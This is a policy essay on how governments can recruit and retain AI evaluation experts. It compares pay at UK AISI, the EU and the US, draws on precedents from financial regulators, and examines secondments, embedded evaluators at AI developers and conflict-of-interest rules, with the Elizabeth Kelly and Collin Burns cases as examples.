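The EU's Staff Regulations set the grades and salaries of all European Commission staff and contain no equivalent of the UK's technical talent allowance. In March 2024 the Commission launched the AI Office's first recruitment of technology specialists, offering them temporary posts as contract agents. Basic pay in the highest of the four contract agent categories starts at about €4,000 a month. The Commission generally keeps contract agents at its headquarters for no more than six years.

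EU pay is better than the basic figure suggests, because staff pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax, and those who move from abroad usually get an expatriation allowance of 16%. Senior posts also pay much more. In late 2024 the Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser to the AI Office at a basic salary of roughly €14,000 a month, or around £145,000 a year. That is the same as UK AISI's highest salary and close to the American ceiling of $197,200 (£148,000).

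The AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people, including technologists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. In 2025 its website still listed more than 125. The shortfall doesn't show that pay is to blame, since EU recruitment is slow for every kind of job. The total also includes lawyers, whom Brussels has never had trouble finding, so it is a poor measure of how many staff could test a model themselves.

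UK AISI has the most flexible arrangement of the three. Its allowance roughly doubles a civil service salary, and class approvals from the Civil Service Commission let it hire quickly. But the approvals only change how the institute recruits, and do not raise a £95,000 salary offer.

### How financial regulators left the pay scale

American financial regulators faced a similar problem, because people who understand banking and securities can earn much more working in those industries. After hundreds of savings and loan associations (specialised mortgage lenders) failed in the 1980s, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA). It let the main banking regulators set pay outside the General Schedule and told them to seek to keep their pay and benefits comparable, so that they wouldn't compete with one another for examiners.

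Congress used pay at other regulators, not on Wall Street, as the benchmark for examiners' salaries. Examiners' pay rose well above that of other officials but never approached what an investment bank would offer. FIRREA is therefore a stronger precedent for leaving the ordinary pay scale than for matching the market. The source of funding also mattered. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded by fees from the national banks it supervises, so Congress didn't have to find the money for higher salaries each year.

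The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, stayed on the General Schedule, and its lawyers and accountants could earn more in industry or at another regulator. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Human Capital Challenges Require Management Attention* (2001) that more than 1,000 employees, about a third of the staff, had left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover among attorneys, accountants and examiners averaged 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate for comparable jobs across the government, and staff named pay as the main reason for leaving.

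Congress gave the SEC the same freedom over pay as the banking regulators in January 2002, in the Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act. That July, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act authorised $102.7 million to fund it, or roughly $34,000 for each of the SEC's approximately 3,000 staff. Turnover then fell below 10% and stayed there for years.

The SEC's experience is the closest thing to a test of the market-pay argument, and it supports the argument, though the timing makes it hard to know how much the raise did. The technology bubble had burst in 2000, so law firms and banks were hiring fewer people by the time the raise arrived, and the SEC's work had become more prominent after Enron. Even with higher pay, the agency had low morale and distrust between staff and managers when GAO reviewed its personnel management in 2013, more than ten years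 after the raise. People may have stayed for the pay while disliking the agency.

Sarbanes-Oxley went further with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which it created to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Congress made the board a private non-profit corporation, so its employees aren't federal officials, and instructed it to pay them salaries comparable to those for similar private-sector jobs. Companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. Its chair earned more than $600,000 a year, well over the US president's salary.

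Such an arrangement lasts only as long as its political support. In 2025, House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The SEC, which approves the PCAOB's budget, then cut the chair's pay for 2026 by about half and the other board members' by about two-fifths. A researcher thinking of leaving a developer for a well-paid public post would have to consider whether the pay would survive the next government.

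In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority collects a levy from the financial firms it regulates and sets its own salaries outside the civil service. UK AISI couldn't copy this easily, because it is a directorate of a government department and has no legal power to charge developers. Parliament would have to give it separate legal status, and a levy would raise the question of whether developers should fund the body that tests their models.

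### What £200,000 each would cost

Suppose the government raised the pay of 100 UK AISI researchers by £200,000 a year each. This would cost £20 million a year. In its research budget to 2029/30, DSIT allocates £66 million to the institute for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, so the raise would take up a third of the allocation in each of those later years.

Employer national insurance, a 15% payroll tax, would add £3 million to the cost of the raise, bringing the total to £23 million if the institute paid the raise as an allowance. If it put the raise into base salary instead, pension contributions would add another £5.8 million, bringing the total to £28.8 million, nearly half the budget.

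The extra £120 million announced in October makes this more affordable. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't specify the period the money covers. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year in total, and the raise would take a little under a quarter of that.

The existing salary bill is small by comparison. If the 100 researchers earn £105,000 on average, it comes to £10.5 million a year, about a sixth of a £60 million budget. The raise would nearly triple the average to £305,000, which is within Anthropic's 2025 salary range for research engineers. The institute could therefore match developers on salary for about £23 million a year. Matching their shares as well, at OpenAI's 2025 average, would cost about £110 million more, nearly twice the institute's regular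 budget.

A finance ministry would object that most of the £20 million would go to people who have already shown they'll work for less. If the raise led 25 more researchers to join or stay, each of them would cost £800,000 a year. The same £23 million could cover the pay, tax and pensions of about 160 more people at Level 5. For work that grows with headcount, such as building more test environments, hiring more people is clearly better value.

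Advocates of market pay reply that the institute is short of experience, not headcount. If nobody on a team has trained a large model, a second team with the same gap won't help much with a strange result. The sensible version of the policy is probably to raise pay only for the few posts that need rare experience and keep the existing scale for everyone else. Twenty such posts would cost £4 million a year before tax, about 7% of the regular budget.

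### Fairness and the bidding race

Other officials already have grounds for complaint. When UK AISI opened, its lowest advertised salary was more than twice the average for a civil servant in London, which The Stack put at about £39,000. Today a Level 7 researcher earns nearly twice as much as a policy official who has the same base salary of £74,605 and may work in the same building. Another £200,000 would bring the researcher's pay to about twice the prime minister's.

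The comparison is more uncomfortable with people who do similar work. In autumn 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for its defence and national security team in Cheltenham at £57,000 to £62,000. The team builds software with the country's security agencies, and the top of the advertised range is £3,000 below UK AISI's lowest level. If UK AISI raised its pay sharply, some of its easiest recruits would come from places like this, and the state as a whole would gain nothing from those moves.

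The usual reply is that the public sector already pays more for scarce skills. A hospital consultant can earn more than the manager who runs the department, and few people object. The allowance also suits this purpose because it is attached to a technical post, and the institute can shrink it as base pay rises, as it did in 2026. I find this convincing for other professions, but not for the Turing Institute's engineers, whose skills are scarce too. A government that accepted the argument would have to raise pay in several places at once, and the costing above would be too low.

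The other common objection is that the state can't outbid AI developers. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, which is more than UK AISI's budget for three years. A developer that wanted to keep someone could beat any public salary within a day.

The institute can recruit without outbidding developers if it makes the pay cut small enough for people who already want the job. A person who would give up £100,000 a year to work there may not give up £300,000. Developers would also have little reason to raise their own pay in response, because a hundred public posts are a small part of the market for AI researchers. A bidding war would start only if the government pursued the handful of people whom every company wants, and the government should expect to lose it.

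A harder worry is that high pay would attract people who care less about the work. Experiments with public pay in several countries have tested this, and they provide evidence on departures as well as recruitment. A government could reduce the risk by paying a large part of the supplement only to researchers who complete a third or fourth year. This would imitate, in cash, developers' shares, which help retain employees partly because they are earned over several years. The offer would then be much less attractive to a recruit who wanted one well-paid year before moving on.

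## The case for borrowing staff and using outside evaluators

Even a government that pays close to market rates has to persuade researchers to leave their employers. People who favour borrowing staff would instead let researchers keep their jobs at a developer or university while they work for the public body for, say, a year. The body then doesn't have to match shares worth several times its own salaries, and the researchers don't have to risk being unable to return to industry later.

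Supporters also doubt that this kind of expertise stays current for long inside a public body. Pre-release access helps UK AISI's researchers keep up with what new models can do, but they don't take part in training runs, so their knowledge of how developers build models starts to go out of date when they arrive. On this view, a steady flow of people who come straight from developers is more useful than permanent staff who worked at one three years ago.

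Borrowing staff can mean that a developer lends a researcher to the government or lets an outside examiner work in its own offices.

### How a secondment works

In an ordinary secondment, the person keeps their pension at the home organisation, and the two organisations sign an agreement covering the other terms. The home organisation usually keeps paying the salary, and the host reimburses all, some or none of it. A manager at the host assigns the work. The agreement also covers confidentiality, who owns anything the person writes or invents, and how either side can end the posting early.

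The hardest part of a secondment to a scrutiny body to agree on is what the secondee may see. A secondee from one developer on a team that tests several could read a rival's unpublished results and perhaps use its unreleased model. The rival might then stop cooperating, which would be easy in Britain, where developers give access voluntarily. Secondees from industry will therefore probably work on projects that no competitor minds sharing, such as building test software or studying models already on the market.

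When the posting ends, the person goes back to their old job with whatever they have learned. Cooling-off periods are poorly suited to borrowed staff, because an agreement that guarantees someone their old job can't also bar them from it.

In Britain, the Civil Service Commission allows departments to take people on secondment without open competition, normally for up to two years. Secondees must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires impartiality. UK AISI has also used looser arrangements. For example, Yarin Gal became its research director while keeping his post at Oxford.

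A company can pay for a public post without lending anyone. In July 2025 the UK government announced a fellowship to place AI engineers in government for a year. Meta funded it with a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute. The fellows don't work for Meta, so they have no job there to protect. But Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open models, and it stood to gain if departments got used to building on them. The fellows build open-source tools for the government and don't test models. The conflict would be much more serious if a developer paid for posts in a team that tested that developer's products.

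American law is stricter about who may lend staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, federal agencies can borrow people from state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits. A posting lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it to four. The agency and the lender negotiate who pays. A borrowed professor can stay on the university's payroll at the university's salary, even if it exceeds the federal pay ceiling, but still has to obey most federal ethics laws.

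Companies aren't on the list, so the US testing unit could borrow a machine learning professor from Stanford this way but not an engineer from OpenAI. An engineer who moved to a university would normally have to work there for at least 90 days before it could lend them. Excluding companies keeps out the lenders with the most obvious stake in the results, along with most of the people who have trained a frontier model.

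Congress has made an exception for the Defense Department, which can exchange staff with companies. The company keeps paying its employee, and the law bars that employee from access to trade secrets and other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to the company. Such a rule would keep borrowed employees from doing much of the work in a unit that tests unreleased models from competing developers.

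### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the US Tech Force, which recruits technologists for short terms and borrows a few of them directly from companies. The US Digital Service, which Barack Obama's administration set up in 2014, had already hired people for two-year terms that it could usually renew for another two years, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). The Trump administration had also just lost many permanent staff, and nearly 20,000 federal IT workers had left by mid-2026.

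OPM wanted about 1,000 recruits in the first group. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, told a House subcommittee early in 2026 that more than 35,000 people had put themselves forward, as FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios touts 'incredible' interest in Tech Force* reports. But only about 10 had started work in May and about 60 in June. On 17 November, almost a year into the scheme, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put the number at "just about 500", around half the target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Later that month the White House also said it was nearly 500, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reported.

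Officials blamed ordinary federal hiring procedures. Dawn Zimmer, the Department of Energy's chief information officer, said that new recruits took a long time to start even after the Tech Force had found them. Pete Waterman, who runs the federal programme FedRAMP, wrote in a post that federal rules favouring military veterans had made hiring difficult for the scheme. The government temporarily put him on leave after the post. Offering shorter jobs evidently doesn't speed up hiring unless someone also changes the rules, as the Civil Service Commission did for UK AISI.

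Most of these recruits are early-career engineers who take a two-year government job and can then try to stay or move to industry. The borrowed staff are employees whom partner companies nominate for management-level roles, and they take unpaid leave and return afterwards. In May, the scheme's director, Kevin Hennecken, said that "15 plus" such people were in the pipeline and that the first would start at OPM itself, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. Borrowed staff are therefore probably a small part of the 500.

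By June, 37 companies had joined Tech Force. The list in MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* includes OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, but not Anthropic. The companies provide training, nominate employees and help recruits find jobs in industry once their terms end. OPM advertises this movement between government and industry as a benefit.

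Borrowed staff receive a federal salary and nothing from their regular employer for the work, but they can keep shares it has already promised them. Section 209 of the federal criminal code forbids outsiders to pay officials for their government service, so OPM asked the Justice Department whether keeping the shares was legal. The department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that it generally was.

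The lawyers considered a hypothetical large technology company that awarded an employee restricted stock units in December 2024. These are promises of shares, delivered in equal quarterly instalments over three years if the employee stays. Someone on leave still counts as an employee, so the instalments continue. The lawyers reasoned that the company had granted the shares for past work and to keep the employee, before anyone had discussed a government posting.

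An engineer who started with $300,000 of such units would receive $100,000 in shares during a year in government, on top of the federal salary, if the share price didn't change. That makes the pay cut much easier to bear. The employer covers the cost of the shares and the government pays an ordinary salary, which is much of the scheme's appeal to a finance ministry.

The legal advice depends on several conditions. The company has to give staff on government leave the same benefits as staff who take comparable leave for other reasons. It should make any discretionary share awards before it nominates someone, and a new award during the posting could break the law. OPM also asked the lawyers to assume borrowed staff would stay out of anything affecting their employer, and told them the staff would work on separate technology projects and would not make policy.

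Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that ethics experts and public-sector lawyers were sceptical of the arrangement. The opinion also relies on a description of recruits that may not fit the people who came. OPM told the lawyers who wrote it that the typical recruit would be young, relatively inexperienced and on a standard pay package, but Hennecken has described the borrowed staff as management-level. Managers are more likely to have individually negotiated share awards, the kind that worried those lawyers most.

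The scheme suits some agencies much better than others. Eric Sidle, the chief information officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, said he would take 50 to 100 of its recruits if he could. An engineer on leave from OpenAI could update that department's computer systems and rarely handle anything involving OpenAI. At the US testing unit, the same engineer would have to avoid every test of an OpenAI model, and perhaps some tests of its rivals, since a bad result for a competitor could raise the value of OpenAI's shares. The lawyers said they hadn't considered start-ups' shares, and their example was a publicly traded company. A privately owned developer would therefore need fresh advice.

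### Examiners inside the developers

Placing examiners inside AI developers avoids some of these problems, because nobody on a developer's payroll has to work for the state. An examiner on site also sees more than someone testing a finished model, who can find out what it does but has to guess what happened in training and which warnings the company ignored. The examiner could also watch the company use its strongest models internally in the months before release.

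On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every company in the industry give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trained them. At Anthropic, evaluators would have a desk, a badge and company computers, and could publish without the company's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

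Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give evaluators similar access. On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator on 18 September, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

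Negotiations over publication were harder than the essay had suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relies on unnamed sources, says that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

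On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. The team had six people, with office space, company hardware and about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes as follows:

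| Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object publicly | – |
| Employee-like access | Much the same as the level above | METR |

OpenAI has been slower. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had recently fired three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Whoever is right, an embedded examiner depends on staff who will talk,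 and staff will say less if they think colleagues lost their jobs over such conversations.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for embedded evaluators to become part of American law. Without a law, a developer can refuse to admit them or change the terms later.

### Resident inspectors and why they move on

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, and nuclear power is another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s, and most operating sites now have at least two. The inspectors have an office at the plant, can enter almost any part of it without notice, and report to the commission. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest American banks, and many of these examiners have worked in the banks' buildings.

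Regulators limit how long inspectors and examiners stay in one place. A resident inspector can normally spend no more than seven years at one nuclear plant, and bank regulators generally replace the lead examiner at a large bank after about five. People who work in the same building for years make friends there and start to share the staff's idea of what is normal. An inspector may also hesitate to report a shift manager whose children go to school with the inspector's. A new inspector needs months to learn the plant, but regulators have decided that rotation is worth the delay.

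Examiners who work on site can still miss problems. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in one office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. Senate investigators later found that the bank had left that office's results out of regular reports to the OCC. Resident inspectors also worked at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio while leaking acid ate a hole most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Workers at the plant found the hole in March 2002.

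JPMorgan's omission is the more worrying example for AI because an embedded evaluator has less power than a bank examiner. Examiners are public officials who can demand records and order a bank to change its practices. METR's staff work under an agreement with Anthropic. If they suspected the company was withholding something, they could say so publicly but couldn't force it to hand anything over. Anthropic also compares its scheme with bank examination but admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

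Rotation would also be harder to arrange in AI. Moving examiners between banks spreads useful experience, and regulators learn a lot by comparing how several banks handle the same risk, but AI developers see that movement as a danger. Measures under discussion in October included having company staff observe the evaluators and stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI after two years would be less likely to identify too closely with either company, but would bring knowledge of Anthropic's secrets to a competitor.

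A public body could examine competing AI companies better than a private evaluator could. Bank examiners see the secrets of competing banks because banks can't refuse them entry and the law makes it a crime to disclose those secrets. A government that wanted rotating AI examiners would probably need both rules.

### Outside evaluators as employers

If outside organisations can hire people whom the state can't, governments might do better to use those organisations' work than to compete with them for staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has advertised research jobs at about $250,000 to $450,000 a year (£190,000 to £340,000), and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive their users, has offered roughly £100,000 to £180,000. Even the top of Apollo's range is well above UK AISI's maximum of £145,000.

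METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Its donors include individuals, charitable foundations and UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The British government therefore already helps pay for experts it doesn't employ. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. Faculty has also done testing for UK AISI, so a government and a developer can end up hiring the same specialists.

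Outside evaluators are small organisations that recruit from the same few people as everyone else. Placing six evaluators at each of the five developers with the most computing power would take 30 people, not counting anyone who tests finished models. Each researcher METR hires is one the US testing unit or UK AISI might have hired. Borrowing from evaluators lets governments use the available experts more flexibly, but it creates few new ones.

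Demand for outside evaluators is likely to grow. Laws in Illinois and California envisage a role for outside auditors or evaluators, although California's 2025 law on frontier AI only requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their risk assessments. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models, The Decoder reported. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested an independent, industry-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to NDTV. FINRA oversees American stockbrokers, who fund it through fees, and it sets its own salaries. An AI version could pay its staff far better than the US testing unit can, though the money would come from the companies it examined.

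Under any of these plans, the state still needs some experts of its own to decide which evaluators are good enough and to notice when a test was too weak or a redaction removed the important part. Evaluation methods aren't yet settled enough for officials to take the reports on trust. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR it was "very difficult" to make sure that results apply outside the test settings. A government that can't tell a good evaluation from a poor one would have to rely on the evaluator's reputation.

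Supporters of borrowing accept this. Ten or twenty officials who could read METR's work critically would cost far less than the hundreds needed to repeat it. But those officials would need much the same experience as the evaluators and would have to be content with reviewing other people's experiments.

### Divided loyalty

Someone whose career and savings depend on a company may go easy on it without meaning to. Britain has had trouble with secondments. In 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the four largest accountancy firms for lending staff to the Treasury to help with new tax rules. The same firms then advised clients on how to use those rules to pay less tax. KPMG, whose staff had helped with a tax break for patents, marketed its advice on it in a brochure.

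The accountants' expertise presumably improved the Treasury's drafting, but the accountants also learned about the rules early, and their firms could sell that knowledge. Defenders of borrowing respond by separating help with testing from policy decisions. A secondee from a developer might build test software or explain how a training run works, while permanent officials choose the tests and write the conclusions. Kupor told Fortune (2026) that OPM would set up guardrails against conflicts of interest in the Tech Force. Recusal, which conflict-of-interest law already requires, adds protection, but the more a body depends on borrowed staff, the more work it has to keep from them.

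Defenders point to stronger safeguards for embedded evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR's team works separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. It can publish its findings without the company's permission, and can say so if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for evaluators on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, evaluators shouldn't be owned or controlled by a developer or have other significant business with one, and no payment should depend on what they find. METR appears to meet these conditions, though David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of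 its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Accenture would find it harder to meet the rule on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but the people who run that group would have a clear reason to dislike a harsh report.

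Careful contracts can't remove the developer's power to choose its evaluator. A company that picks the evaluator can decline to renew the contract after an embarrassing report, and the evaluator knows this while writing it. Anthropic has said that in the long run funding for outside evaluation should come from pooled or government sources. If a public body held the contract and selected the team, a developer couldn't drop an evaluator it disliked, and the body could send the same team to several companies in turn.

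## The case for putting independence first

Even if a developer can't drop its evaluators, it could still hope to hire them. People who put independence first therefore care more about whether anyone who runs a test can profit from the result than about who signs the contract.

People who put independence first argue that findings are hard to check. Outsiders don't have the unreleased model and often don't get the full report, so they judge a finding partly by who produced it. If the examiners own shares in the developer or hope to work there next year, a good result for the developer or a bad one for a rival looks biased. Even an honest examiner can't prove that the shares made no difference, so a minister or competitor who dislikes the finding has an easy reason to ignore it.

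A warning about AI can be more credible when the person giving it has no financial stake in the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a post warning that AI could end humanity. The post soon had more than 115 million views. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his shares would have vested. Critics often dismiss such warnings as a way of making AI companies look powerful and therefore valuable, but Coxon could answer that he no longer had "anything to gain" from a higher valuation.

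A body that put independence first would recruit mainly from universities and security agencies, train its own people, and turn away some of the best-qualified applicants. Supporters accept that loss because a reputation for favouring industry could remain after the staff responsible have left, whereas a body can improve its skills in a few years.

### Rules on shares, jobs and lobbying

Disclosure is the mildest tool. Senior American officials publish a list of their assets and income, and many junior staff whose decisions could affect companies file a confidential version with their agency. Disclosure leaves the conflict in place but lets someone other than the official judge how serious it is.

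Selling the shares removes that conflict. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, bars many of its staff, along with their spouses and minor children, from owning shares in the companies it regulates. American officials who sell shares to meet ethics requirements can postpone capital gains tax if they get a certificate first and move the money into government bonds or broad investment funds.

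Recusal deals with one decision at a time. Section 208 of the US federal criminal code forbids officials to work on a specific matter that would affect their own finances, their spouse's, or those of a company with which they are discussing a job. A deliberate breach can bring up to five years in prison. Under a separate ethics rule, officials must normally stay out of matters in which a former employer is a party, such as a test of its product, for a year after leaving it, even if they have no shares left. Their agency can authorise them to take part.

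Rules on what people do after leaving vary a great deal, and most of them restrict lobbying instead of employment:

| Rule | Who it covers | What it restricts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US post-employment law | All federal officials | Contacting the government for someone else about a specific matter they worked on | Permanent |
| US post-employment law | Senior officials | Contacting their former agency to seek official action | 1 year |
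| US bank examiner law | Senior examiners of a particular bank | Taking paid work from that bank | 1 year |
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Permanent secretaries, who run departments | Starting an outside job | Normally at least 3 months |
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Directors general and above | Lobbying the government | Normally 2 years |
| EU Staff Regulations | Senior officials | Lobbying former colleagues | Normally 1 year |

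The American ban on contacting a former agency would not apply to nearly all people who test models. In 2026 it mainly covers officials with basic pay of at least $197,220 (86.5% of Level II of the Executive Schedule), and ordinary federal salaries are capped at $197,200.

The bank examiner law is the closest model for AI. Congress passed it in 2004 after a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington, where the government's lead examiner had taken an executive job at the bank he supervised. The ban applies to anyone who was the bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months at the agency. If they take the job anyway, the regulator can have them removed from it, bar them from the industry for up to five years or seek a fine. UK AISI has no power over developers, so a similar rule there would have to rely on the researcher's contract or a new law.

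Britain's Business Appointment Rules cover ministers, special advisers and civil servants. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until the government closed it in October 2025. Critics had complained that it could do little when people ignored it. Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and the most senior officials apply to the Civil Service Commission, which also approves UK AISI's exceptions from open competition. Departments decide the other cases.

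UK AISI's researchers rank far below the officials in the table. Civil servants at their level need permission to take a new job only in certain circumstances, for example if they have had access to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors. Anyone who has tested unreleased models from several developers has probably had such access. The department can then make them wait before starting or limit what they work on, but there is no criminal penalty for breaking these conditions.

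### Shares with no ready buyer

A recruit from Google DeepMind or Meta can usually sell vested shares in a day, because Meta and DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded. Employees of a private developer normally need the company's permission to sell, and often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell a limited number of shares to investors at a set price. Some hold units that turn into shares only when the company goes public or is bought.

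Private sales do happen. Fortune spoke to an Anthropic investor who had recently sold a stake on the secondary market, where investors trade holdings in private companies. But an outside investor may have bought on better terms than an employee gets, and can usually afford to accept a low price.

A shareholder who needs the company's permission to sell also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take vested equity from departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI said it would not take the equity away and released former employees from the agreements. A public examiner waiting to sell shares in a developer's next tender offer would have a similar worry about publishing a harsh report.

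The sums could easily outweigh a public salary. If a UK AISI researcher still held $2 million of a developer's shares and a bad test result cut the company's value by 5%, the researcher would lose $100,000 (£75,000), most of a year's pay at the £85,000 to £95,000 level. American law lets officials keep up to $15,000 of a company's shares, but only if the shares are publicly traded, so this exemption would not cover shares in a private developer.

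Some owners can give their shares away. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Few engineers could afford to do the same with most of their savings. A blind trust, in which a manager handles someone's investments without telling them what they are, doesn't help much either, because the owner knows the trust holds the shares until the manager finds a buyer.

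A recruit who can't sell their shares in a developer faces the same recusals as an engineer on loan from one. Suppose a team has three people from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, all with unsold shares. Three of them could test each company's models if they had to avoid only their former employer, but nobody could test either company's models if they also had to avoid their former employer's rival.

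This makes it easier to recruit from Google DeepMind than from OpenAI or Anthropic, as Britain's residence rules for security clearance already do. The difference may shrink. The Greek news site Dnews reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Former staff could then sell their shares easily once any initial restrictions ended. But a listing would also create a new problem for examiners, because unpublished test results for a listed company could be inside information.

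### Elizabeth Kelly

Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer who had advised President Biden on economic policy, became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Two months later the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as the institute's head of AI safety. That August the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. In the autumn it tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart.

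Kelly left in February 2025, shortly after the change of president. Later that year she joined Anthropic to lead its work on "beneficial deployments", which helps schools, charities and health organisations use Claude.

There is no public evidence that the institute went easy on Anthropic or that Kelly broke a rule. Technical staff ran the tests, and a second government took part in the work on Claude. If Kelly had worked personally on the 2024 agreement, the post-employment law would have permanently barred her from representing Anthropic to the government on it. The law probably also barred her from approaching her old agency for a year, but it let her take the job immediately. Under a version of the bank examiner law that covered AI, she would have had to wait until February 2026.

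Kelly's case shows a limit of disclosure. She presumably didn't know in 2024 where she would work next, so she had nothing to disclose, yet anyone who reads the institute's work on Claude today can find out that its director later joined Anthropic. Only a waiting period addresses the doubt this raises, and only partly, since an official can still hope for a job that is a year away. Economists have studied whether such hopes change how officials behave, with mixed results.

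### Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the US institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Burns had done safety research at OpenAI and, according to his LinkedIn profile, had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job.

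According to MeriTalk and the Financial Express, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder version, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. An official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article originally described Burns as leaving the centre, and a note at the end acknowledges the change.

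His replacement, Chris Fall, had trained as a neuroscientist, run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, and then spent nearly four years at the research non-profit MITRE. He had plenty of government experience but had not worked at a frontier developer.

The decision makes good sense as a way to control conflicts of interest. Burns would have moved almost directly from Anthropic to running the government's tests of Anthropic. The ethics rule on former employers would normally have kept him away from the company's models for a year, and any shares he still held would have prolonged the conflict.

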